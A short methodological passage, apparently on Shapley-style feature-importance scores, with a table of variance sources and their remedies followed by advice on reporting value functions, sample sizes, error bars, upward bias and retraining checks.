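| Sampled background data | More background rows | Draw a new background sample |
| Few explained rows | More explained rows | Resample the explained rows |
| Fitted model | More training data | Retrain on resampled data |

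A report should first state whether the ranking describes one fitted model or the relationship in the population. It should also name the value function and the algorithm, and give the numbers of background rows, explained rows and draws per row. Scores for a fitted model need error bars for sampling and a check for upward bias. For claims about the population, the report should also show how the scores change when the model is retrained, as they often do when features are correlated. A low score that stays above zero across retrained models is still not evidence that the outcome depends on the feature, because the scores from those models can share the same upward bias.
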